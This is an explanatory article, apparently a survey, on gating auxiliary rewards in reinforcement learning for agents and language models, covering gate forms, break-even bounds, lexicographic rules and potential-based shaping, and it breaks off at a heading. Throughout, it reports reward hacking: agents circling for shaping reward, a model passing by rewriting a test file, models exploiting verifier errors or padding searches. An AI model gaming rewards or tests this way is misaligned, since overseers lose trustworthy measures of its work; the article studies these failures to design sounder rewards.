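# Gating auxiliary rewards on task success or context in reinforcement learning

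## What auxiliary rewards are and how they can be gated

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number, called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Often the only score that really matters is whether the agent solved the task, but designers tend to add a smaller, auxiliary reward for something they hope will accompany success, such as heading toward a goal, keeping an answer short, or looking things up. If the agent can earn this auxiliary reward on every attempt, it may learn to collect it and neglect the task. A common remedy is gating, which means giving the auxiliary reward only on attempts that solved the task, or only in situations specified in advance. However, an agent that never succeeds never receives a reward that depends on success,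 so that reward can't help it learn when it most needs help.

Some vocabulary is unavoidable. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it can be in, the policy gives every available action a probability. An attempt (the literature also says trajectory, rollout or episode) is one run from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

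$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an attempt is one complete response. The discount factor is usually 1. A verifier, the program or judge that decides whether the attempt succeeded, typically gives a single reward at the end.

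The task reward is the reward for solving the task, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. An auxiliary reward is an extra reward or penalty for a behaviour or an intermediate step. A positive auxiliary reward is called a bonus.

### Why designers add a second reward

Success can be too rare to learn from. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves a 20-step problem about once in 87 attempts and a 40-step problem about once in 7,500. Until the model succeeds, every attempt scores 0, so the training algorithm has no differences in score to learn from. A reward for partial progress provides those differences.

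Rewarding only success can also give a model too little guidance on how to do a task. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys the problem of "overthinking", in which models write long, redundant chains of reasoning even for trivial questions. A right answer receives the same reward of 1 whether it took fifty tokens or ten thousand, so the reward must also account for length if shorter answers are preferred.

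How a bonus should affect the finished policy depends on which of these problems it is meant to solve. If it is meant to speed up learning, the finished policy should look as if the bonus had never existed. Potential-based shaping suits this purpose because it rewards the discounted change in a score assigned to states, which under stated conditions leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If the bonus is meant to produce a lasting behaviour, it succeeds only if the finished policy shows that behaviour. Yang and colleagues define reward shaping broadly enough to cover both uses, while requiring that it not substantially alter the optimal policy. That requirement suits bonuses that speed up learning, but it fits a length penalty, one of their own examples, less well, because the penalty is meant to change what the best response looks like.

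A question-answering model might earn 1 for a right answer and a bonus of 0.3 for checking its answer with a search. The developer may want the bonus only as a temporary training aid, because a weak model that looks things up will find right answers sooner, or may want the model to keep checking its answers permanently. If the bonus is ungated, the designer adds it to the task reward whenever the model searches. A right answer then earns 1.3 with a search and 1 without one. A wrong answer earns 0.3 with a search and 0 without one, which is a problem because the model can earn reward without answering correctly.

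### How an ungated bonus goes wrong

In the standard cautionary example, Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), an agent had to learn to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that keeps falling over will rarely reach a distant goal by luck, so rewarding it for moving toward the goal is an obvious way to help. According to a later account in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent learned to ride in small circles, collecting reward for moving toward the goal without ever reaching it.

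An agent can gain reward by riding in circles only if the penalty for riding away from the goal is smaller than the reward for riding toward it. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every metre toward a distant goal and no penalty for moving away. Riding a loop ten metres across then gives it a reward of 10 per lap, for as many laps as it rides. With a penalty of 1 for every metre away, each lap would net zero, which is roughly the idea behind potential-based shaping.

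Other agents have exploited auxiliary rewards in the same way. The same 2024 paper describes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) reports an experiment with a car in a valley, which must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb out. With a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley simply added to its reward, the agent learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. In each case, the rewarded behaviour was a fair sign of progress early in learning, but stopped being one once the agent could produce it at will.

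### The forms of gate

Without gating, the total reward is $R = r + b$, where $r$ is the task reward and $b$ is the auxiliary reward.

A success gate pays the auxiliary reward only on attempts that solved the task:

$$R = \begin{cases} r + b & \text{if the attempt succeeded} \\ r & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

With a success gate, a wrong answer in the search example earns 0 whether or not the agent searched. In the bicycle example, a ride that circles forever would earn nothing, but one that circles a hundred times and then arrives would collect all the bonuses from circling. The gate prevents the bonus from replacing success, but the agent can still overdo the rewarded behaviour before it succeeds, so published recipes usually pair the gate with a cap.

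Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, do this in the first phase of their training method for reasoning models. Their bonus depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens: high when the model is undecided, low when it is nearly certain. They had observed that correct reasoning shows more and deeper drops in entropy than incorrect reasoning. So they add up the drops and divide by the logarithm of the reasoning's length to get a score $E$. The reward is

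$$R = \begin{cases} \min(1 + 0.3\,E,\; 1.5) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it is incorrect} \\ 0 & \text{if the verifier cannot parse it} \end{cases}$$

The 0.1 is a small reward for using the required format. Jiang and colleagues gate the bonus so that the model cannot earn it with reasoning that has the right shape but reaches a wrong answer. They divide by the logarithm because a raw sum would grow with length, and a model could then pad a correct answer to accumulate more drops, which the gate would not prevent.

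Many tasks have partial success. Let $s$ be a graded score between 0 and 1. A threshold gate opens at a chosen level $\tau$ of that score:

$$R = r + b \quad \text{if } s \geq \tau, \qquad R = r \quad \text{otherwise}$$

With $\tau = 0.8$, a program that passes eight of ten tests gets the full bonus, while one that passes seven gets none. A smooth gate avoids this jump by scaling the bonus $b$ with the score $s$. The simplest form is $R = r + s\,b$.

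Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, use a smooth gate to train a search agent. Their search engine is sensitive to wording, so the agent may have to rephrase a query many times before the right page appears, and they want it to persist. A language-model judge gives each answer a grade $y$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The task reward is $0.9y$, and the bonus for $N$ tool calls is

$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N,\; 0.15) \times 0.9y$$

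Each tool call adds 0.5% of the task reward, up to 15% at thirty calls. Nong and colleagues then subtract penalties for malformed or repetitive output and clip the total. They say they worry that an unconditional reward for tool use would encourage redundant searches or reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better). The bonus also has a low threshold gate, since an answer graded 0 gets none and one graded 0.25 gets some.

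Before penalties and clipping, a fully correct answer earns 0.9 with no tool calls and 1.035 with thirty, while a "mostly correct" answer with thirty calls earns about 0.78. Extra calls never lift the reward for a worse grade above the reward for a better one, anywhere on the scale. Between two fully correct answers, the one with more calls earns more, up to thirty calls, even if the extra calls found nothing. The gate does not filter out this padding when the answer is correct, so only the cap limits it.

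Brevity needs a different rule, because a success gate on a length reward would leave long wrong answers unpunished. A one-sided gate lets a failed attempt lose auxiliary reward but never gain it:

$$R = \begin{cases} r + b & \text{if the attempt succeeded} \\ r + \min(0, b) & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

The second phase of ERR+ works this way. The model writes several responses to each question. Jiang and colleagues set $b = 0.3 \tanh(-0.5z)$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response's length exceeds the group's average, so $b$ stays between −0.3 and 0.3. A correct response one standard deviation shorter than average earns about 1.14, while an equally short wrong one stays at 0.1. A correct response one standard deviation longer than average earns about 0.86, and an equally long wrong one earns about −0.04. According to Jiang and colleagues, an earlier reasoning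 model, Kimi k1.5, scaled its length penalties by the group's extremes. They chose tanh because, on a linear scale, a single response that reaches the token limit reduces the differences among all the others to almost nothing.

Comparing each response's length with that of other responses to the same question is meant to avoid penalising hard questions, where every response runs long, but it only partly succeeds. If the model gets a question wrong every time, the longer failures still score below the shorter ones, so training still favours brevity on questions where more thought might have helped.

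A context gate looks at the situation and pays the auxiliary reward only in specified ones, such as certain prompts, difficulties or stages of training. With $C$ for the set of situations that qualify:

$$R = r + b \quad \text{if the situation is in } C, \qquad R = r \quad \text{otherwise}$$

An early recipe appears in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), where an agent moves between panoramic photographs of a city to reach a destination. Arriving means coming within 100 metres, for a reward $r^g$. The agent can also earn early rewards on the approach:

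$$r_t = \max\left(0,\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{200 - d_t}{100}\right)\right) \times r^g$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the goal in metres. The agent gets nothing beyond 200 metres and half the goal reward at 150 metres. It can earn this reward only once per panorama, and only while it is getting closer to the goal. The stated purpose is to stop the agent from collecting early rewards around the goal. Requiring the agent to get closer would not alone have stopped the bicycle agent, which got closer on part of every lap. Rewarding each panorama only once means that a second lap earns nothing more. The paper acknowledges that a longer route past more panoramas could still earn slightly more than a short one, so it reports only the rewards at the goal when it compares agents.

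A context gate does not check for success. If the developer of the question-answering model rewards searches only on questions about recent events, a wrong answer with a search still earns 0.3 on those questions. Designers can combine success and context conditions, as ERR+ in effect does by giving the entropy bonus only for correct answers and only in the first phase of training.

Conversely, the task reward can depend on an auxiliary goal such as brevity. ThinkPrune, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, gives no reward to any response over a token limit, even a correct one. This is much harsher than any of the gates above.

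### How rewards become a learning signal

Many current methods for language models do not use the total reward directly. They compare several attempts at the same prompt, and what counts is how far each attempt stands above or below the others. This is the group-relative advantage. For attempt $i$,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The training algorithm makes the tokens of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and those of an attempt with a negative advantage less likely. ERR+ compares 8 attempts per prompt and LexiHorizon 16.

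Suppose the question-answering model produces one attempt of each of the four kinds, with an ungated bonus. The rewards are 1.3, 1, 0.3 and 0, which average 0.65. Subtracting the average from each reward leaves 0.65, 0.35, −0.35 and −0.65. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference, about 0.52. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the advantages in the table, which also shows the same four attempts under a success gate.

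| Attempt | Ungated reward | Advantage | Success-gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with search | 1.3 | +1.25 | 1.3 | +1.24 |
| Right, no search | 1.0 | +0.67 | 1.0 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, with search | 0.3 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Wrong, no search | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | −0.98 |

Without the gate, the algorithm discourages a wrong answer about half as strongly if it came with a search, whereas with the gate it discourages both wrong answers equally. If all four attempts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason for having a bonus, because when every response is correct and earns exactly 1, the algorithm can't favour the ones with better reasoning.

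### Two ways for a means to become an end

People who worry that a bonus will turn a behaviour into an end in itself may mean either of two problems, and a gate may help more with one than with the other.

The reward function may favour the behaviour even when it harms task performance. Suppose the question-answering model is right 60% of the time without a search but only 40% of the time with one, because the results confuse it. The ungated reward averages 0.6 without searching and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 with it, including the 0.3 search bonus. Searching therefore earns more reward despite lowering accuracy, and a better training algorithm would only learn to search faster.

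*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small reward for an intermediate step can make it optimal for an agent to stop pursuing the goal. Its example has a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large number $M$. From the common state, the agent reaches the stepping stone with probability $\epsilon$ per try, which is small. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the common state. If $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 1/100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, a little under 1 per step. Suppose the designer changes the stepping stone's reward from −1 to 5, a twentieth of the goal's value. Staying there then earns 5 per step, while completing rounds earns about 1.03. The best policy under the new reward is to stay on the stepping stone forever, which earns −1 per step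 under the true reward, the worst possible result.

That example depends on a layout in which the goal is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to occupy. Marklund and colleagues say their theorem covers only this example, though they expect the problem to occur more widely. They also score an endless run by its average reward per step, whereas a language model's response ends and the verifier grades it once. The bicycle agent is closer to their setting than the question-answering model is.

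The other problem is that the trained model may keep up the behaviour out of habit where it no longer helps, even though the reward function was sound on every question it trained on. Even if checking improved the answers in training and the developer gated the bonus properly, the finished model might still run a search to add two and two, or run one after a user has asked it not to. Zhu and Li cite related studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning often went on reasoning at length when told to skip straight to the answer, while models trained to imitate worked examples complied. These studies compare different models, and length may not have earned a bonus in any of them, so they provide little evidence about gates, but they do suggest that a trained behaviour can persist after it stops being useful.

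Calculating rewards from the reward function is enough to reveal the first problem before training, but detecting habit requires testing the trained model on questions where the behaviour no longer earns reward.

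## Theory: what a success gate does to the best policy

A success gate would help the model whose accuracy fell from 60% to 40% when it searched. If the designer gives the 0.3 bonus only for right answers, searching earns an average reward of 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, less than the 0.6 for not searching, so the model does better not to search. But the gate would fail if the model were right 50% of the time without searching. Searching would then still earn more, even though the model would lose one in five of its right answers.

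### The two objectives

Let the task reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $\lambda$ be the bonus for an attempt that shows the behaviour. With an ungated bonus, a policy's expected reward is

$$J_{\text{ungated}} = P(\text{success}) + \lambda\, P(\text{behaviour})$$

A gated bonus requires success and the behaviour in the same attempt:

$$J_{\text{gated}} = P(\text{success}) + \lambda\, P(\text{success and behaviour}) = P(\text{success})\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\, P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{success})\bigr)$$

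Here $P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{success})$ is the share of successful attempts that show the behaviour. In the ungated objective, success and behaviour are separate terms of a sum, so more of one can make up for less of the other. In the gated objective, the success rate multiplies everything else. Behaviour on failed attempts doesn't count, so a gated bonus neither encourages nor discourages the model from checking its answers to questions it can't solve.

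Now take two policies for the same question. One never checks its answer and succeeds with probability $p_0$. The other always checks and succeeds with probability $p_1$. The first earns $p_0$ with or without a gate. The second earns $p_1 + \lambda$ without a gate and $p_1(1 + \lambda)$ with one. Always checking therefore earns more when

$$\text{ungated:}\quad p_0 - p_1 < \lambda \qquad\qquad \text{gated:}\quad \frac{p_1}{p_0} > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

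Suppose checking lowers success from 50% to 40% and $\lambda = 0.3$. Without the gate, the return is 0.50 for a policy that doesn't check and 0.70 for one that does. With the gate, the returns are 0.50 and 0.52. The gate cuts the advantage of checking from 0.20 to 0.02, but the policy that checks still has the higher return, even though it solves fewer tasks. Not checking gives a higher return only if checking lowers success below 0.5/1.3, or about 38.5%.

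The gate matters most on hard questions. If the model solves a question 5% of the time without checking, the ungated bonus makes checking worthwhile even if the success rate falls to zero, because the guaranteed bonus of 0.3 is more than the expected reward of 0.05 without checking. With the gate, checking raises the expected reward only if the success rate stays above about 3.8%.

| Success without checking | Success needed for checking to pay, ungated | Success needed for checking to pay, gated |
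|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | 73.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 38.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 15.4% |
| 5% | 0% | 3.8% |

On easy questions the two thresholds are fairly close, since nearly every attempt succeeds and the gate is nearly always open.

A policy that checks at random on some fraction of attempts earns a weighted average of the returns from always checking and never checking, so it can't beat the better of the two. The best policy for a question is therefore to always check or never check, unless the two returns are equal, in which case the choice makes no difference. A small change in $\lambda$, or in how much checking hurts, can switch the best policy between always checking and never checking.

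### What the gate guarantees

With the gate, a failure earns 0 and a success earns at least 1 as long as the bonus is never negative, so a success always earns more than a failure. This is also true of an ungated bonus of 0.3, since a failure with a check earns only 0.3, but the gate guarantees it for a bonus of any size, including one that accumulates over an attempt as the bicycle agent's did. A policy that never succeeds also earns nothing with the gate, but could earn $\lambda$ on every attempt without it.

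These guarantees cover only single attempts and policies that never succeed. They don't ensure that the policy with the highest success rate gets the most reward on average, because a policy that succeeds less often can make up for it with higher rewards when it does succeed.

There is a limit to how far that can go. Let $p^*$ be the highest success rate that any policy can reach. The policy that reaches it earns at least $p^*$ under the gate, whether or not it collects any bonus. A policy with success rate $p$ earns at most $p(1+\lambda)$, which it gets by showing the behaviour on every success. So the success rate of the best gated policy must satisfy

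$$p \geq \frac{p^*}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the best gated policy keeps at least 77% of the attainable success. For an ungated bonus, the same argument gives only $p \geq p^* - \lambda$, which rules out nothing when $p^*$ is 30% or less, because the bound is then zero or negative.

The bound holds only if the bonus has a maximum, which is another reason for the caps in published recipes. LexiHorizon caps its bonus at 15% of the task reward, which guarantees that the best policy keeps at least 87% of the highest attainable average grade, before accounting for LexiHorizon's other penalties. If a gated bonus has no cap, the best policy isn't guaranteed any particular success rate.

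The bound holds for each question separately only if the model can learn to treat questions differently. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model succeeds on 95% of the easy ones whether or not it checks, and on 5% of the hard ones without checking and none with it. A model that can tell them apart earns the highest average gated reward, 0.64, by checking only on the easy ones. If it can learn only one habit for all questions, always checking earns 0.62 and never checking earns 0.50. The model then checks on every question and solves none of the hard ones, but its average success falls only from 50% to 47.5%, well within the bound.

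### What the best policy can still do

A gated model can still trade correctness for behaviour points, although *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models with one or a few processors, claims otherwise. The book recommends gating and argues that it prevents this trade because wrong answers earn no behaviour points. Wrong answers do earn none, but the model that drops from 50% to 40% gives up some correct answers and earns more for the rest.

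*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly claims that threshold gates force the model always to maximise the prioritised reward first. In its maths experiment, a correct answer earns 1, and a correct answer within 4,000 tokens earns another 1, so $\lambda = 1$ and the break-even ratio is one half. If a model were right 60% of the time with long answers and 35% of the time within the limit, short answers would earn 0.70 on average and long ones 0.60. The best policy would then give up 25 points of accuracy, even though correctness is the prioritised reward. One of the gated runs ended up two points less accurate on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, than the model had been before training, although a drop that small could have other causes.

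If checking leaves the success rate unchanged ($p_1 = p_0$), the best policy under either reward checks every time, even on a problem as simple as two plus two. Where checking raises the success rate, the task reward alone already makes it the best choice, so a bonus can change the choice between always and never checking only where checking leaves the success rate unchanged or lowers it. A designer who wants checks only where they improve answers therefore has no use for a bonus in the finished policy, gated or not, and can justify one only as an aid to learning. A designer who wants the behaviour for its own sake, as with brevity, does need the bonus to change the best policy, and has to decide how much success to give up for it.

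A success gate rewards a behaviour whether it produced the success or merely accompanied it. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right 25% of the time and earns 0.25 on average. If it runs a search, ignores the results and guesses anyway, it earns 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.325. The search adds 0.075, which is less than the 0.3 it would add without a gate but still gives the model a reason to search.

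A smooth gate gives up some of the ordering between attempts as well. Verma trained a search agent with the reward

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,A, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

where $F$, called the F1 score, measures from 0 to 1 how far the answer's words overlap with a reference answer. $A$ is the sum of the auxiliary terms: a bonus for answers that rest on the retrieved passages, minus penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. The factor $F\,\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. With $A = 0.5$, an answer with $F = 0.8$ earns about 1.08, more than the 1.00 for a perfect answer with $A = 0$. LexiHorizon's smaller bonus avoids this.

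All of this assumes that the verifier is right, but the gate opens whenever the verifier accepts an answer, even a wrong one. Suppose checking lowers true success from 50% to 30%, well below break-even, but answers that cite a search look more convincing, so the verifier wrongly accepts another 10% of attempts. The model then earns 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 with checking, more than the 0.50 it earns without. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that what a developer can observe during training is generally not enough to detect the wrongly accepted answers. The paper's correction relies on additional feedback from audits of whether answers are correct.

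A multiplicative gate can limit the damage. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the verifier's output (1 or 0) by a style score between 0 and 1 from a discriminator, a second model trained to tell human work from the first model's output. A cheat that passes the verifier but looks nothing like human work can therefore earn close to zero. In the paper, this happened on a task where the model can pass by rewriting the test file. With a reward of $1 + \lambda$, an accepted cheat always earns at least 1.

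Multiplying correctness by a style score protects success less strongly. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a style score of 0.1 earns 0.09, while one that is right 20% of the time with a score of 0.5 earns 0.10. Damani and colleagues argue that the product makes correctness the primary objective and needs no coefficient to balance it against style, but the range of the style score sets that balance, as a coefficient would. Because the score can be arbitrarily close to zero, there is no equivalent of the 77% floor.

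### A rule that never trades success away

A designer could rule out such trades by comparing policies on success rate first and using the behaviour only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic order. Under this rule, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time without checking ranks above one that succeeds 49.9% of the time with checking.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies this strict priority rule with safety first, and mentions reaching a goal first and saving time second as another use. It shows that no single numerical reward can represent such preferences in general. Preferences that maximise the expected value of one number must satisfy continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a success with a check, B a success without one, and C a failure. A gated bonus of 0.3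 satisfies continuity, because a 76.9% chance (1/1.3) of A, and otherwise C, is exactly as good as a certain B. Under strict priority no such gamble exists, because a certain A is better than B and any chance of failure, however small, makes the gamble worse than B.

Shrinking the bonus moves the break-even ratio toward 1 without ever reaching it. On a known task, that may be good enough. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. Suppose every policy except the most successful one has a success rate at least $\delta$ lower. Then the most successful policy stays best if

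$$\text{ungated:}\quad \lambda < \delta \qquad\qquad \text{gated:}\quad \lambda < \frac{\delta}{p^* - \delta}$$

If the rewarded behaviour lowers the success rate from 50% to 40%, an ungated bonus must stay below 0.1 to leave the best policy unchanged, and a gated one must stay below 0.25. If the behaviour lowers the rate from 5% to 4%, the ungated limit falls to 0.01 but the gated limit stays at 0.25. A gate therefore allows a much larger bonus on hard questions, though the designer still has to know roughly how much the behaviour lowers the success rate.

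Strict priority needs special training algorithms. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that maximise a first reward and then, among the policies that do so, a second. Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so the algorithms treat options within a small tolerance of the best as equal. For a single decision about whether to check, a fixed tolerance has the same effect as an ungated bonus of that size, since both allow checking as long as it lowers the success rate by no more than that amount. With a tolerance of 0.05, the success rate on a question the policy would otherwise get right 5% of the time could fall to zero. The algorithms also allow a tolerance set as a proportion of the best value. In the same decision, a proportional tolerance of 23% gives the same break-even point as a gated bonus of 0.3, so the gate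 acts as a strict priority rule with a large tolerance.

Their rule differs from a gate when the agent can't succeed. In a driving simulation, Skalse and colleagues put avoiding collisions first and reaching the destination second. None of the algorithms learned to collide much less often than a random driver, but they did improve at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, which is a fair description when the second objective is useful. But if the second objective were a bonus for searching, their rule would teach a model that can't solve the task to search anyway, whereas a gated bonus would give that model no reward.

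Proofs that these methods work require demanding conditions. Skalse and colleagues prove that one family of their algorithms converges to the right policy if the states and actions are finite and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. A designer generally can't know that gap in advance. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Shakerinava and colleagues say that objectives that truly can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice. For example, most developers would probably accept a 0.1% loss in accuracy for answers half as long.

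A reward that a paper calls "lexicographic" may not have this property. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains models to write research ideas, uses the term for a reward based on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. As printed, the reward gives an idea that meets at least four primary items one point for each primary item it meets and nothing for the secondary ones. Any other idea gets a point for each item it meets of either kind. An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore scores 7, while an idea that meets all five primary items scores 5. This reverses a success gate, since the secondary items add to the reward only when the idea meets fewer than four primary items.

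### When a gated penalty makes failure pay

The guarantees above fail once the auxiliary reward can be negative. Suppose a designer gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, then subtracts a penalty $c$ from correct answers that run too long. A long correct answer then gets $1 - c$. If $c$ is greater than 1, this is less than the reward for a wrong answer, so the best policy answers incorrectly whenever a correct answer would have to be too long.

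Verma's reward can fall into this trap because its gate multiplies penalties as well as bonuses. If the auxiliary terms add up to −1.5, a perfect answer earns about −0.10 and a completely wrong one earns 0. A perfect answer can rank too low even when its total reward is positive. If the terms add up to −1.2, it earns 0.12, while a half-right answer earns 0.13. Whether the terms can get this low depends on their weights and on how many penalties one attempt can collect, so a designer should calculate the worst case before training.

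Damani and colleagues state the requirement as a positivity condition called "positive affinity". They write the expected reward as the pass rate times the average style score, so if that average is negative, a higher pass rate lowers the expected reward. They compare four ways of turning the discriminator's probability $D$ that a human wrote the answer into a score. One of them, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, fails the condition because it is negative whenever $D$ is below one half. With this score, a correct answer with $D = 0.1$ earns −2.2, while a wrong one earns 0. They use $D$ itself, which is never negative.

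Even when correct answers earn a positive reward on average, some can earn less than a failure. Suppose 90% of a model's correct answers are short and earn 1, and 10% are long and earn −0.5. The average is 0.85, but on questions that need a long answer, the model still earns more by failing. To ensure that no failure outranks a success, the reward must be positive for each correct answer, as it is with $D$.

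The factorisation behind the condition also needs a correction. As printed, it multiplies the pass rate by the average style score over all the model's outputs, which gives the expected reward only if style and correctness are uncorrelated. Suppose half the outputs are correct, and the correct ones score 0.8 for style while the wrong ones score 0.2. The true expected reward is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, but the printed formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average must cover only correct outputs, for the same reason that the gated objective contains $P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{success})$ and not $P(\text{behaviour})$. The correction does little harm to the method, since Damani and colleagues already train the discriminator only on correct outputs.

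A penalty below 1 avoids the trap but can still lower the success rate. With $c = 0.5$, a long answer must be more than twice as likely to be right as a short one to have a higher expected reward. If a model solves a question 30% of the time with a short answer and 55% of the time with a long one, the expected rewards are 0.30 and 0.275, so the best policy gives the short answer and is 25 points less accurate. ERR+ limits this loss by capping its length penalty at 0.3.

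Verma's gate also removes penalties from failed attempts, while the one-sided gate in ERR+ keeps them. Under Verma's gate, a completely wrong answer earns 0 whether the search agent ran two searches or forty. In a later chapter on web agents, Verma puts only rewards such as efficiency inside the gate and leaves safety rules, output format and a penalty for repetitive loops outside it. This discourages bad behaviour on every attempt, but the penalties still need a cap. A successful attempt with 1.2 in penalties earns −0.2 whether they are inside or outside the gate, which is less than the 0 earned by a failed attempt with no penalties.

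## Theory: how gating relates to potential-based shaping

Under a success gate, a solved attempt keeps its auxiliary reward, so that reward can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping takes the auxiliary reward back out of the total by the end of every attempt, solved or not. The designer assigns each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

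$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), $F$ rewards each increase in potential and penalizes each decrease by the same measure, so riding in circles, as the bicycle agent did, would earn no net shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding $F$ to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

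### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof uses the optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward $r$ and everything after it:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right]$$

Ng and colleagues subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. On the right, they also add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and take it away again inside the maximum:

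$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \bigl( Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s') \bigr) \right]$$

The first three terms in the brackets are the task reward plus $F$. The line is therefore the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with $Q^* - \Phi$ as the Q-function, so $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ is the optimal Q-value with shaping. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the Q-value of every action in state $s$, so the best action doesn't change.

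The same identity holds for the Q-values of any policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. This matters for language models because they rarely reach the optimal policy.

The theorem holds for any potential, but Ng and colleagues suggest approximating the best expected return from each state. If $\Phi(s)$ equals that return, an optimal action receives a shaped reward of zero on average and a worse action receives less, so the agent can judge an action almost immediately. In one of their test problems, an agent crossing a grid receives a reward of $-1$ per step, and each move has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another, the agent must pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag, which shows that a bonus for reaching intermediate steps can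 take a potential-based form.

### Why an attempt must end at zero potential

The original theorem covers tasks that never end or that have a single final state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when attempts can end in different states. Over an attempt of $N$ steps, the potential of every intermediate state enters the return twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. These pairs cancel, even with discounting, and the sum telescopes. If $U$ is the return without shaping, the return with shaping is

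$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the agent's choices, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ can because the agent's actions determine where the attempt ends.

Grześ gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the agent earns $1000\gamma$ for stepping to the first ending and $100 + 10\gamma$ for stepping to the second. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, these are 900 and 109. The agent prefers the first ending whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its reward is 0.

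The solution is to treat the potential of the last state in each attempt as zero, whichever state that is. A state can keep its usual potential in attempts that pass through it and continue. The shaping reward on the final step then subtracts all the remaining potential, and the two endings are worth 0 and 100 again. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving the shaping reward out of the final step, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the two endings can also differ in potential.

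The potential must also be reset when an attempt runs out of time. Suppose a language model gains 0.1 of potential for each plausible step of reasoning, and the training code fails to reset the potential when it cuts off a response at the token limit. A response that fills the limit with forty plausible steps would keep 4 points, while a correct answer earns 1, so the model would maximize its reward by never finishing.

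### Two kinds of refund

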